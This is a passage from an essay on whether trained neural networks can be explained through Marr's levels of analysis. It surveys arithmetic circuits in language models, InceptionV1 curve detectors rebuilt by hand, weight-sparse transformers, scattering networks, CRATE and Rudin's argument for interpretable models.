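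Other models may rely on something closer to a principle. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found that three medium-sized models represent numbers partly as angles on circles. On a circle with ten steps, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. Circles with more steps can keep track of higher-place digits in the same way. This explanation is short and shows why the method works, so it comes close to Type 1.

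*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", which is a Type 2 theory. Many units each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and add a little support to the answers that fit. The two accounts are compatible if the heuristics take the circular representations of numbers as input, but then the short explanation covers only part of the process.

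In all of these studies, the researchers knew the computational theory beforehand. So did the experimenters who studied "a" and "an", who took the rule from English grammar and looked for its representation. Nobody has a comparable rule for recognising a rabbit, so it is much harder to say what DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries contribute.

### Is a training objective a computational theory?

He and colleagues doubt that knowing a neural network's training objective is enough to explain the network at the top level. They acknowledge that its aims are technically known, because engineers write the objective, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the aims of a brain region. But a language model can do far more than predict the next word, just as people can do more than reproduce, although evolution selected only for reproduction.

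Marr would probably have agreed with the doubt. In his 1977 essay, he wrote that "take the opponent's king" defines the goal of chess but hardly describes the computational problem of doing so. "Give each photograph the right label" has the same weakness. It doesn't mention edges, surfaces or lighting, so it gives no reason to expect one intermediate step rather than another.

An objective also leaves much of the network's behaviour open. If a network learns to add from examples with numbers up to 49, it can score perfectly on them whether it adds correctly in general or answers 98 for every larger sum. Marr's rules for the cash register don't determine addition uniquely either, although he wanted them to and thought they did. A shop that added the cubes of the prices and charged the cube root of the total would satisfy all the rules, but it would charge about 4.50 for two items that cost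 3 and 4. Marr needed a further rule, for example that raising one price by 1 raises the bill by 1. If even addition is this hard to specify, a training objective for photographs is unlikely to be a complete computational theory.

But an objective can explain some things that a study of circuits would miss. In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of them when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when the answer was an unlikely one. This gap makes sense in a system that has learned to predict text, even though the cipher works the same way for both kinds of answer. The same group later found that o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, did much better but was still sensitive to how likely the answer was.

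Davies and Khakzar describe a solution suggested by Jessica Hamrick and Shakir Mohamed, which is to apply Marr's levels to the learning process. For a program that learns to play video games, the computational level is the task of choosing actions that earn the most reward, the algorithmic level is the training method, and the implementation level includes the network's design. The objective is a proper computational theory of the training, but none of these levels describes what the trained network represents.

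Poggio (2012) went further in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, adding learning as a level above computation and evolution as a level above that. Poggio, a former co-author of Marr's, argued that engineers who know how a machine learns can build it without knowing which algorithms it will end up with. He printed objections from two colleagues with the paper. Keith Nishihara thought that learning has its own theory, algorithms and mechanisms, and so belongs alongside vision rather than above it. Joel Leibo couldn't see how a system could be completely described at the level of learning alone. In the same paper, Poggio called deep networks "likely to be just a distraction", a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Engineers then used deep networks to build recognisers without understanding their algorithms, as his argument implied they could.

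The visitors who saw Belongie's program mistake a pumpkin for a tiger wanted to know which mistakes to expect. Knowing the training method wouldn't have been enough, because two networks with the same objective can make different mistakes. ResNet-50, for example, made different mistakes when trained on ordinary photographs than when trained on repainted ones.

### A neuroscientist's methods on a microprocessor

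Marr thought that recording single elements in an ordinary computer would be unlikely to reveal what they were doing. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors, had it start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall), and analysed it with methods neuroscientists use on brains. Engineers already understood the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check the results.

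First they removed one transistor at a time. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 kept all the games from starting. Removing any of the other 385 stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, but a careless observer might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors also seemed tuned to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although their function had nothing to do with brightness. Statistical methods picked up the chip's clock signal, but none of the analyses revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

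Complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that bottom-up methods will succeed. Chris Olah has pointed out that people who study artificial networks can record every unit, read every connection and repeat any experiment, which neuroscientists can't do. But Jonas and Kording could do all of this too, and their methods still fell short.

Jonas and Kording warned against applying the result directly to brains, which work in parallel, have far more connections per element and evolved. The behaviour they chose, starting a game, also made the test harder because it uses nearly every part of the chip. A short program that only adds two numbers would have made the adder easier to find. An experimenter who suspected an adder could also have copied its output from one run into another and checked whether the result changed as predicted. This test, in the style of causal abstraction, requires a hypothesis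 about the algorithm, but the methods in the study were meant to work without one.

Another reply is that vision networks are a different kind of system from the chip. Marr noted that brains had seemed easier to understand this way than computers, because physiologists did find cells with recognisable functions. Bau's rotation test showed that vision networks also have units with recognisable functions. The chip's games are programs stored in memory, and the same transistors run all of them. A unit in InceptionV1, however, applies the same calculation to every photograph, so it makes sense to ask what it detects.

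Language models are harder to classify. Their weights stay fixed too, but the prompt determines whether the same units help write a recipe or check a proof, much as the program in memory determines which game the chip plays. A researcher who removes units and watches the effect on a single task may therefore wrongly conclude that the units are specific to that task, as with the Donkey Kong transistors, and would have to test many other tasks to notice the mistake.

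## Can a learned feature be explained well enough to rebuild it by hand?

Marr's complaint about hand-detectors suggests that programming a feature is a stricter test of an explanation than naming it. Wherever the explanation has a gap, the programmer doesn't know which number to choose. Philosophers of science call this step recomposition. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, describes it as an optional stage after researchers have taken a mechanism apart and worked out what each part does. At that stage, an interpretability researcher does the job Lowe did when he wrote SIFT. The best-known attempt is to rebuild the units in InceptionV1 that respond to curves.

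### Ten units in the fifth layer

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to spend a week studying ten units in the network's fifth layer, but the work that became *Curve Detectors* (2020) took months. They claimed each unit responds to curves at one orientation, over a wide range of sizes and regardless of colour, brightness or texture. They also pointed out that finding curves in all kinds of photographs was arguably still unsolved in classical computer vision, so engineers could not simply look up how to build such a feature.

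Activation maximisation produced a picture of a curve every time, even when the program had to make varied pictures. To find out how one of the units, number 379, responds to ordinary photographs, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing the unit's responses. Clear curves produced the strongest responses, and values near zero came mostly from straight lines. The unit sets negative values to zero, but before that step the most negative ones came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the orientation that produces the strongest response.

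Many of the pictures that activated unit 379 most were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied the activity of each unit in the layer below by the weight connecting it to unit 379. The products add up to the response, apart from a constant, and the largest ones came from the curves in the pictures. The products also revealed faint curves in some pictures that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

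The rarity of clear curves remains a difficulty. Unit 379 responds in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and most of these weak responses are to something other than a clear curve. Cammarata and colleagues argued that strong responses matter more to later layers, so they weighted each response by its size. If a unit responds to 90 other patterns with a strength of 1 and to 10 curves with a strength of 30, curves cause only 10% of its responses but 300/390, or 77%, of its total activity. For unit 379, clear and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. The faint curves make this plausible, but 45% is a lot to explain this way.

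Drawings gave cleaner results because the experimenters could set the radius and orientation. Some drawn curves raised a unit's response to 24 standard deviations above its average. Drawn corners excited the units less than curves did, but the response grew as the corners became rounder. However, barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations.

### Writing the weights by hand

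In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out how the network builds these units. Gabor filters feed simple line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small-curve detectors, and these feed the ten units. At each position along the curve, the weights are positive for lines that run in the curve's direction there.

A much simplified curve detector could use the formula

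c = max( 0, Σ W(p, θ) · L(p, θ) − 1 ), with W(p, θ) = cos( 2(θ − τ(p)) ),

where L(p, θ) is the response of a line detector for angle θ at position p, and τ(p) is the angle of the curve at that position. (The factor 2 is there because a line turned by 180 degrees is the same line.) Take an arch that rises at 45 degrees on the left, is flat in the middle and falls at 45 degrees on the right. A matching arch scores 1 at each of the three positions, so the sum is 3 and the unit responds with 2. A horizontal line scores 1 in the middle and 0 on either side, which the subtraction cancels. A bowl scores −1, 1 and −1, so it ends up at −2 before the unit sets it to zero. Unit 379 showed the same order in photographs, with curves at the top, straight lines near zero and opposing curves at the bottom.

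Rotating the positions and angles together gives a detector for any other orientation. The real circuit has about 50,000 weights, but many of its units are rotated copies of one another, so a person has to understand only about a fiftieth of the weights.

Chris Olah tested this account with what he called a "clean room reimplementation", a programmers' term for rewriting software without copying its code. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. Cammarata later extended it. The handmade and learned units responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of sizes and orientations, but the handmade units were less tolerant of different colours and textures. Olah and Cammarata had explained the geometry well enough to program it but had only described the tolerance for colour and texture.

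Similar responses also don't prove that the rebuilt and learned detectors work in the same way. An engineer who had never seen InceptionV1 could write a curve detector that responded to drawn curves too. The case for this explanation therefore depends on both the rebuilt units and the learned weights from which Olah and Cammarata derived it.

A harder test would remove the learned units from InceptionV1, install the handmade ones in their place and measure how much of the lost accuracy comes back:

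recovery = (accuracy with handmade units − accuracy without the units) / (original accuracy − accuracy without the units).

If a network recognised 80% of photographs normally, 70% without the units and 78% with handmade ones, the handmade units would have recovered 8 of the 10 lost percentage points, or 80% of the loss. Responses to drawn curves don't measure this recovery and may not predict it well. The textbook formulas that Lindeberg's group put into ConvNeXt also looked much like the learned filters, but they reduced the network's accuracy a lot.

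The explanation also doesn't account for everything the learned units do. They respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, an effect Cammarata and colleagues call "combing". An engineer writing a curve detector would have had no reason to include it. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that combing may come from wheel spokes and the marks on clock faces, help to detect fur, or be a side effect of how the network tells a line from a repeating texture, but they don't favour any of these explanations. Combing also occurs in other networks, including ones trained on scenes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

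### Missing curve detectors

The ten units also left gaps at some orientations, where none of them responded strongly. Cammarata and colleagues thought "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with eight times as many entries as units on part of the same layer. Some entries closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. One double curve unit split mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third entry that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton raised the penalty on active entries, the third entry weakened and the other two strengthened, which suggests that the third entry was a by-product of the method.

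The earlier explanation of the ten units can still be right, but because of superposition, other curve detectors are spread over combinations of units. Someone could rebuild all ten units perfectly and still leave out some of the information about curves that the next layer receives.

Gorton calls the study a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. The study covered only the layer's branch with 5 by 5 filters. Gorton later found that even the features most concentrated in this branch had about a fifth of their positive weight elsewhere, so this dictionary probably missed some too. In 2020 Olah challenged researchers to understand a single network completely and suggested InceptionV1. Five years later, Bozoukov wrote that more work remained on the network as a whole.

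### Transformers with few connections

Researchers can train a network so that there is less to explain, instead of trying to explain a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

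Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a program looks for the smallest circuit that can still perform it. The program fixes every node (a single unit or channel) outside the circuit at its average value, and accepts the circuit if its loss is at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with the same loss on code in general.

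One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person could write its nine weights by hand. In the first layer, one unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text. Suppose the first unit gives the mark an attention score of 5 and the other 19 tokens (words or symbols) score 0. The mark then gets exp(5)/(exp(5) + 19), or 89%, of the attention. If the second unit is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head passes on 0.89 or −0.89, and the sign determines which mark the model writes.

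A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It uses 7 nodes and 4 connections to compute

depth = (opening brackets so far) / (tokens so far),

and chooses two brackets if the result is high enough. With a threshold of 0.15, two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2 and the correct answer. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the same two brackets give 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one. An extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should cause the opposite mistake. Gao and colleagues tried both tricks, and both worked. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability. Belongie had explained his tiger program's mistake only after it happened, but here the researchers predicted the mistakes from the circuit beforehand.

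These were favourable cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so the researchers hope that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

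### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit that performs a task may not work the way the full model does. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained similar models on short stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. The researcher then used the pruning program to look for a circuit that performed a nonsensical task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". The program found one with about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. Removing many nodes can produce a new behaviour if those nodes had been cancelling out the effects of the ones that remain.

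Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near 0 in these same-gender sentences.

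When the replication removed nodes, it set them to zero instead of their average, which usually made the circuits smaller and perhaps less faithful. Its author blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because a prediction about long lists, based on the circuit, held in the full model. But pruning is a weaker test than Olah's program, because it keeps the trained weights and only deletes parts of the network.

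A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models, including the small language model Pythia-70m. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining it on one task isn't enough.

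### The cost of sparsity and the reach into dense models

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two side by side, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. When they changed the sparse model's node for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change on a task about colons had a weaker effect. The dense model had only four layers, and steering it through one node falls far short of rebuilding its circuit.

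Other attempts to find a simpler substitute for part of a dense network have had mixed results. Andrade (2025), in *Isolating sparse category computing circuits deep neural*, pruned a vision network separately for each category. The circuits kept 90.9% of the unpruned network's accuracy on average, but each still contained about half of the network. For language, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a token accuracy of only 59% for its best cross-layer transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that approximates a network's calculations with a small number of active, readable features.

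Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuits to look for in larger ones. They also suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need automated help to read them. They accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, and these would fall under Marr's Type 2 theories.

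## Can accurate networks be built from principles instead of explained afterwards?

Gao and colleagues made networks easier to understand by limiting the number of weights, but training still determined what the weights computed. Other researchers start from properties that a good representation should have and derive the computation from them, as in scale-space theory for single filters. Like the feature engineers, they still demand understandable representations. The best of their networks come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks of similar size, but all of these also contain trained weights.

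### The scattering transform

*Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) sets three requirements for a representation of an image or sound. It should stay the same when the input shifts, change only a little when the input is slightly deformed, and keep fine detail. The strengths of the frequencies in a Fourier transform meet the first requirement but fail the second. For example, stretching a picture by 1% turns a pattern of 10 stripes into 9.9 and a pattern of 200 stripes into 198. If each peak in the spectrum is one unit wide, the 10-stripe peak still overlaps its old position, but the 200-stripe peak has moved two units and no longer does.

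Wavelets avoid this problem. They are small waves of many sizes and angles, much like Gabor filters, with weights that add up to zero. Wavelets that respond to finer stripes cover a wider band of frequencies, so a frequency shift from 200 to 198 stays well inside the band.

The scattering transform applies wavelets ψ, takes the size of each response and averages it with a Gaussian window φ. For a picture f, it computes

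S₀ = f ∗ φ

S₁(λ) = |f ∗ ψ(λ)| ∗ φ

S₂(λ, μ) = | |f ∗ ψ(λ)| ∗ ψ(μ) | ∗ φ,

where λ and μ each stand for one size and angle. Each wavelet has a cosine half and a sine half. On a row of stripes, their responses might be (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) at four neighbouring positions. The average of these is zero, as it would be for any stripes. But the modulus, √(a² + b²) for a response (a, b), is 1 at every position, so its average is 1, and shifting the stripes doesn't change it.

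Averaging discards the arrangement of the responses. For example, 2, 0, 2, 0 and 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same average. The second round of wavelets, which SIFT's histograms lack, recovers some of this information, because a wavelet of the right size responds to the alternation in the first list but not to the second.

Mallat proved that the transform never increases the distance between two inputs:

‖S(f) − S(h)‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖.

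He also proved a bound for deformations. If each point x moves by τ(x), and the stretching is nowhere too strong, a transform with fewer than m rounds of wavelets changes by at most

C · m · ‖f‖ · K(τ).

K(τ) is the sum of three terms: the largest movement divided by the width of the window, the strongest stretching times a logarithmic factor, and the sharpest bending. If a whole picture shifts by two pixels and the window is 16 pixels wide, only the first term is nonzero, and K(τ) is 1/8.

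This is the kind of guarantee that the questioner in Florence wanted from Krizhevsky, and it covers stretching and bending as well as movement. But Mallat proves only that some constant C exists, so an engineer can't use the bound to calculate how much a particular photograph can deform before a classifier makes a mistake. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that pictures of different objects will end up far apart.

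### Scattering in place of early layers

Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre (2013), in *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering*, classified the Caltech photographs using a two-layer scattering network with no learned filters, and reported that it worked well. ImageNet was much harder. Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, trained a linear classifier on scattering features, and its first guess was right for 17.4% of images, compared with 12.9% for a network with random filters. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) reports that learned networks are much more accurate than any predefined representation on image collections this complex.

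Oyallon and colleagues therefore built hybrids, in which scattering replaces the early layers and only the later layers are trained. In one hybrid, scattering describes a picture at 28 by 28 positions, with 217 numbers per colour channel at each position. One number is a local average, 24 come from the first round of wavelets (three sizes at eight angles) and 192 come from the second. A ten-layer residual network then learns to classify pictures from these numbers.

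| Network | Early layers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Scattering | 17.4% |
| Local encoder | Scattering | 57.0% |
| AlexNet | Learned | 56.9% |
| ResNet-10 | Scattering | 68.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Learned | 68.9% |
| ResNet-200 | Learned | 78.3% |

The comparison with ResNet-18 shows that early layers don't have to be learned. But the hybrid didn't need less training overall, since it had 12.8 million parameters to ResNet-18's 11.7 million. The learned layers account for the difference between 17.4% and 68.7%. Much deeper trained networks were already far ahead, and *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still describes a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks.

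As with other fixed features, scattering helped most when there were few labelled pictures. With 500 training pictures from CIFAR-10, a hybrid reached 54.7% accuracy, compared with 46.5% for an ordinary wide residual network. With all 50,000, the ordinary network reached 95.7% and the hybrid 93.1%.

The design also made the first learned layer easier to interpret. The local encoder in the table processes each square of 16 by 16 pixels separately, and every number it receives belongs to a known size and angle. Oyallon and colleagues could therefore plot the encoder's weights against angle. The weights mostly varied slowly with angle, which means the layer sums responses at neighbouring angles and so becomes less sensitive to small rotations. To test this, they expressed the weights as waves along the angle and set 80% of the wave coefficients to zero. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage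 points without retraining. They didn't give a similar account of the encoder's next two layers.

In another experiment, they replaced the scattering stage of an already trained CIFAR-10 hybrid with a five-layer network and trained only the new layers. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A learned stage can therefore do nearly the same job, but Mallat's proof doesn't apply to it.

The proof didn't protect the scattering network from deliberate attacks either. Oyallon and colleagues slightly changed a photograph of a tiger cat, and their linear classifier labeled it a magnetic compass. The scattering features can't change more than the photograph does, but the classifier can multiply the change. If the photograph changes by 1 in the most damaging direction and the classifier's weight vector has a norm of 50, a score can change by up to 50.

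Later work changes which parts of the network are fixed and which are learned. *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) keeps the spatial wavelets fixed and learns how to mix the channels. *Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) instead adjusts the wavelets during training. On CIFAR-10, adjustable wavelets worked best with sixteen filters per size, but fixed scattering did worse with sixteen than with eight. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) starts with a network that computes the scattering transform exactly, then fine-tunes its weights. The original proof does not automatically apply to the fine-tuned network. Fixed scattering is still used where stability matters, as in *Beyond classification* (2026).

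### Gabor and sinc filters

A less ambitious approach is to prescribe only the shape of the filters. Alekseev and Bobe (2019), in *GaborNet*, required every first-layer filter in AlexNet to be a Gabor function and trained only its frequency, angle, phase and size. On ImageNet, the network reached 56.01% accuracy, compared with 56.68% for ordinary AlexNet. On a smaller set of cat and dog images, the same constraint raised a different network's accuracy by about six percentage points.

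Sarwar, Panda and Roy (2017), in *Gabor Filter Assisted Energy Efficient Fast Learning Convolutional Neural Networks*, fixed the filters completely to save energy during training. On handwritten digits, their small network lost 0.62 percentage points of accuracy when the first layer was fixed and 5.85 when both convolutional layers were. The larger loss may have come less from the Gabor shapes than from the second layer's lack of trainable weights for mixing the first layer's maps. The ConvNeXt networks with frozen textbook filters kept such weights in every layer and lost almost nothing. The digit result therefore may not confirm LeCun's remark that nobody can design the second layer by hand.

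Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, tested adjustable Gabor filters against attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They replaced the first three layers of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, with layers of these filters. Accuracy fell from 92.03% to 91.35% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures but rose from 23.63% to 30.11% on attacked ones. The improvement was fairly consistent across networks, though sometimes tiny, and AlexNet did slightly worse under the weakest attack. VGG16 lost 3.05 percentage points on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories.

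The Gabor formula also allowed Pérez and colleagues to calculate an upper limit on how much a filter can amplify a change in its input. They added a term to the training objective that lowers this limit, which raised VGG16's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures a little further, to 30.69%. The limit is lowest when the filter shrinks to a single point, but such a filter can't detect an edge, so the objective has to balance stability against usefulness. The calculation covers only the Gabor layers. If each of 16 layers can double a change, the whole network may multiply it by up to 65,536, and preventing one layer from amplifying changes only halves that number.

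In speech, Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio did something similar in 2018 with SincNet. Each of its first-layer filters passes the frequencies between f₁ and f₂:

g(n) = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x.

Training adjusts only the two frequency limits of each SincNet filter. Eighty filters, each 251 readings long, need 160 trained numbers instead of 20,080, and an engineer can read each filter as, for example, "300 to 420 Hz". In recognising 2,484 speakers from the Librispeech collection, SincNet had an error rate of 0.96%, compared with 1.00% for a network with unconstrained filters. SincNet's filters started on the mel scale, as LEAF's did, so the same doubt applies to their final positions.

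### Rate reduction and CRATE

Yi Ma, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the University of Hong Kong, wants to derive every layer of a network from one objective. His group measures how many bits it takes to describe a set of n feature lists to within an error ε. If the lists are the columns of Z and each has d entries, the coding rate is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + d/(nε²) · Z·Zᵀ ).

The rate is higher when the lists spread over more directions. Rate reduction is the rate for all the lists together minus the average of the rates for each class, weighted by class size. Maximising it spreads the classes apart while keeping each class compact.

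Suppose ε is 1 and there are two pictures of cats and two of dogs. If all four have the features (2, 0), the rate is 1.58 bits for the whole set and for each class, so the reduction is 0. If the dogs have (0, 2) instead, the rate is 2.32 bits for the whole set and still 1.58 for each class, so the reduction is 0.74. The objective is therefore higher for features that put cats and dogs in perpendicular directions.

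To turn the objective into a network, the group "unrolls" an optimisation program, which means that each step of the program becomes a layer. In 2023, Yaodong Yu, Sam Buchanan and colleagues did this for a transformer in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. They called the result CRATE. Its objective for a picture's tokens Z is to maximise

R(Z) − Σ R(U(k)ᵀ·Z) − λ · (number of nonzero entries in Z), summed over k,

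where each U(k) is a small set of directions. The second term asks the tokens to be compact when measured along these directions, and the third asks for few active entries.

Each layer has two steps. The first reduces the second term. With one token, one coordinate z and natural logarithms, that term is ½ log(1 + z²), and its slope is z/(1 + z²), or roughly z − z³. If z is 0.5, moving down by half the approximate slope gives 0.3125. The z³ part is the token multiplied by its similarity to itself, z·z. With many tokens, it becomes a sum over all of them, weighted by similarity. After a softmax, which turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, this is the attention operation of a transformer:

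(U(k)ᵀ·Z) · softmax( (U(k)ᵀ·Z)ᵀ · (U(k)ᵀ·Z) ).

An ordinary transformer uses three separately trained matrices here, and CRATE needs only one. The second step is one round of sparse coding with a dictionary D,

new Z = max(0, Z + η·Dᵀ·(Z − D·Z) − ηλ),

and it takes the place of the ordinary transformer's two-layer network.

Unlike this derivation, the published CRATE adds the result of attention to the token without first shrinking the token, which in the small example would move z from 0.5 to 0.5625, away from the goal. It also uses a freely trained matrix to convert the result back into token form, so training can correct the direction, but the derivation doesn't guarantee that it will. Yu and colleagues therefore measured trained networks and found that the tokens mostly became more compact and sparser from layer to layer.

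With about 23 million parameters and training on ImageNet alone, CRATE reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a vision transformer of about the same size. A CRATE more than three times as large reached only 71.3%. In 2024 the group reported 85.1% for a much larger version, CRATE-α, which was first trained on a bigger collection of photographs. To make the design scale, the group enlarged the dictionary, added a second one and inserted another shortcut connection, so some of the improvement came from loosening the original derivation. A 2025 variant, the Token Statistics Transformer, uses a different formula for the rate and avoids comparing every pair of tokens. It reached 77.9% with about 23 million parameters, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary vision transformer of that size.

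The derivation explains why a layer has attention followed by a sparse step, why one matrix can replace three, and which quantities should fall as the tokens pass through the network. It doesn't determine the entries of U(k) and D, which ordinary training sets separately in each layer by reducing classification errors. A CRATE trained on birds would have the same equations as one trained on X-rays but different matrices, and explaining why the bird network mistook a heron for a stork would require examining its matrices. In Marr's terms, the group has something like a Type 1 theory of a layer, but not of recognising birds.

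### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable by design. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box in every case would be an equivalent model and could replace the black box. If the explanation is wrong in a tenth of cases, a judge or doctor can't know whether the present case is one of them. She also criticised saliency maps, because they show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it, and the maps for two different answers can look almost the same.

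Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its formula is secret and can use more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues found a short rule that is about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant has more than three prior offences, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences. A defendant can check the information entered and dispute it. The rule may still be unjust because it counts youth and sex against a person, but anyone who reads it can see this.

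Rudin's claim that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy is most convincing for data like these, where each input is meaningful. She acknowledges that interpretable models can be difficult to build, but argues that if many models are about equally accurate, at least one may well be simple. Nobody has found a comparable rule for photographs, where a single pixel means nothing by itself.

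Her group has tried to extend the approach to vision. In 2019, Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues presented ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored parts of training pictures. It then adds up the similarities using known weights, so a person can trace an answer to a head or wing that looks like a stored one. This last step is as readable as a linear classifier, but the similarities come from a convolutional network whose weights are no easier to read than those of AlexNet. In 2021, Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to a picture could make ProtoPNet match a stored part to a region that looked nothing like it.

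The same objection applies to scattering hybrids, Gabor layers and CRATE. Their designers can justify the form of some or all of the calculations, but most of the numbers still come from training, and finding out what those numbers represent requires the methods that interpretability researchers use on ordinary networks. The designs can make that work easier, as the angle labels did for Oyallon and colleagues. Rudin's demand is reasonable today for a bail decision based on a few meaningful facts, but her own group's network for recognising birds meets it only in the last step.

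## Does finding familiar features answer the opacity objection or sharpen it?

Trained networks contain edge filters that an engineer in 1990 would have recognised. Two opposite arguments start from this finding. The hopeful one runs as follows:

1. Trained networks contain features that people understand.
2. The same features appear in many different networks.
3. Researchers can therefore study the parts of networks one at a time and so come to understand the whole.

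Chris Olah's group defended much the same position in *Zoom In*, though it called its claims speculative. A feature engineer could reply with a sceptical argument:

1. The features that people understand in networks are the ones they knew already.
2. Networks became more accurate than hand-designed systems because of everything else they learned.
3. The unexplained part of a network is therefore the part that matters.

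If the sceptical argument is right, each Gabor filter found in a network strengthens the opacity objection, because it shows that the features people can explain are not the source of the network's success.

### The eight patterns' share of a network

ConvNeXt V2 Tiny makes it possible to put a number on the explained part. Lindeberg and colleagues describe the network as having three blocks of layers with 96 channels, three with 192, nine with 384 and three with 768. Each channel has one spatial filter per block, which makes

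3·96 + 3·192 + 9·384 + 3·768 = 6,624 filters.

The spatial filters have 49 weights each, or 324,576 altogether. A block with C channels also has two pointwise layers, one that expands the channels to 4C and one that reduces them to C again. These two layers need 8C² weights, or about 25.9 million over all the blocks. The remaining layers bring the network's total to about 28.6 million. The eight patterns describe only the spatial filters, which make up 1.1% of that total. The filters' share of a block's weights also shrinks with depth, from 6% at 96 channels to 0.8% at 768.

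The number of weights is a poor measure of importance, however. Within a block, only the spatial filters compare one position with another. When Babaiee and colleagues replaced them with eight random patterns, accuracy fell to 0.10%, compared with 76.7% for the eight learned patterns. Scrambling the pointwise weights and keeping the filters would presumably do just as much damage, so the 76.6-point difference doesn't show that the other 99% of the network contributes almost nothing. The network needs both the filters and the pointwise weights, and its accuracy can't be divided between them.

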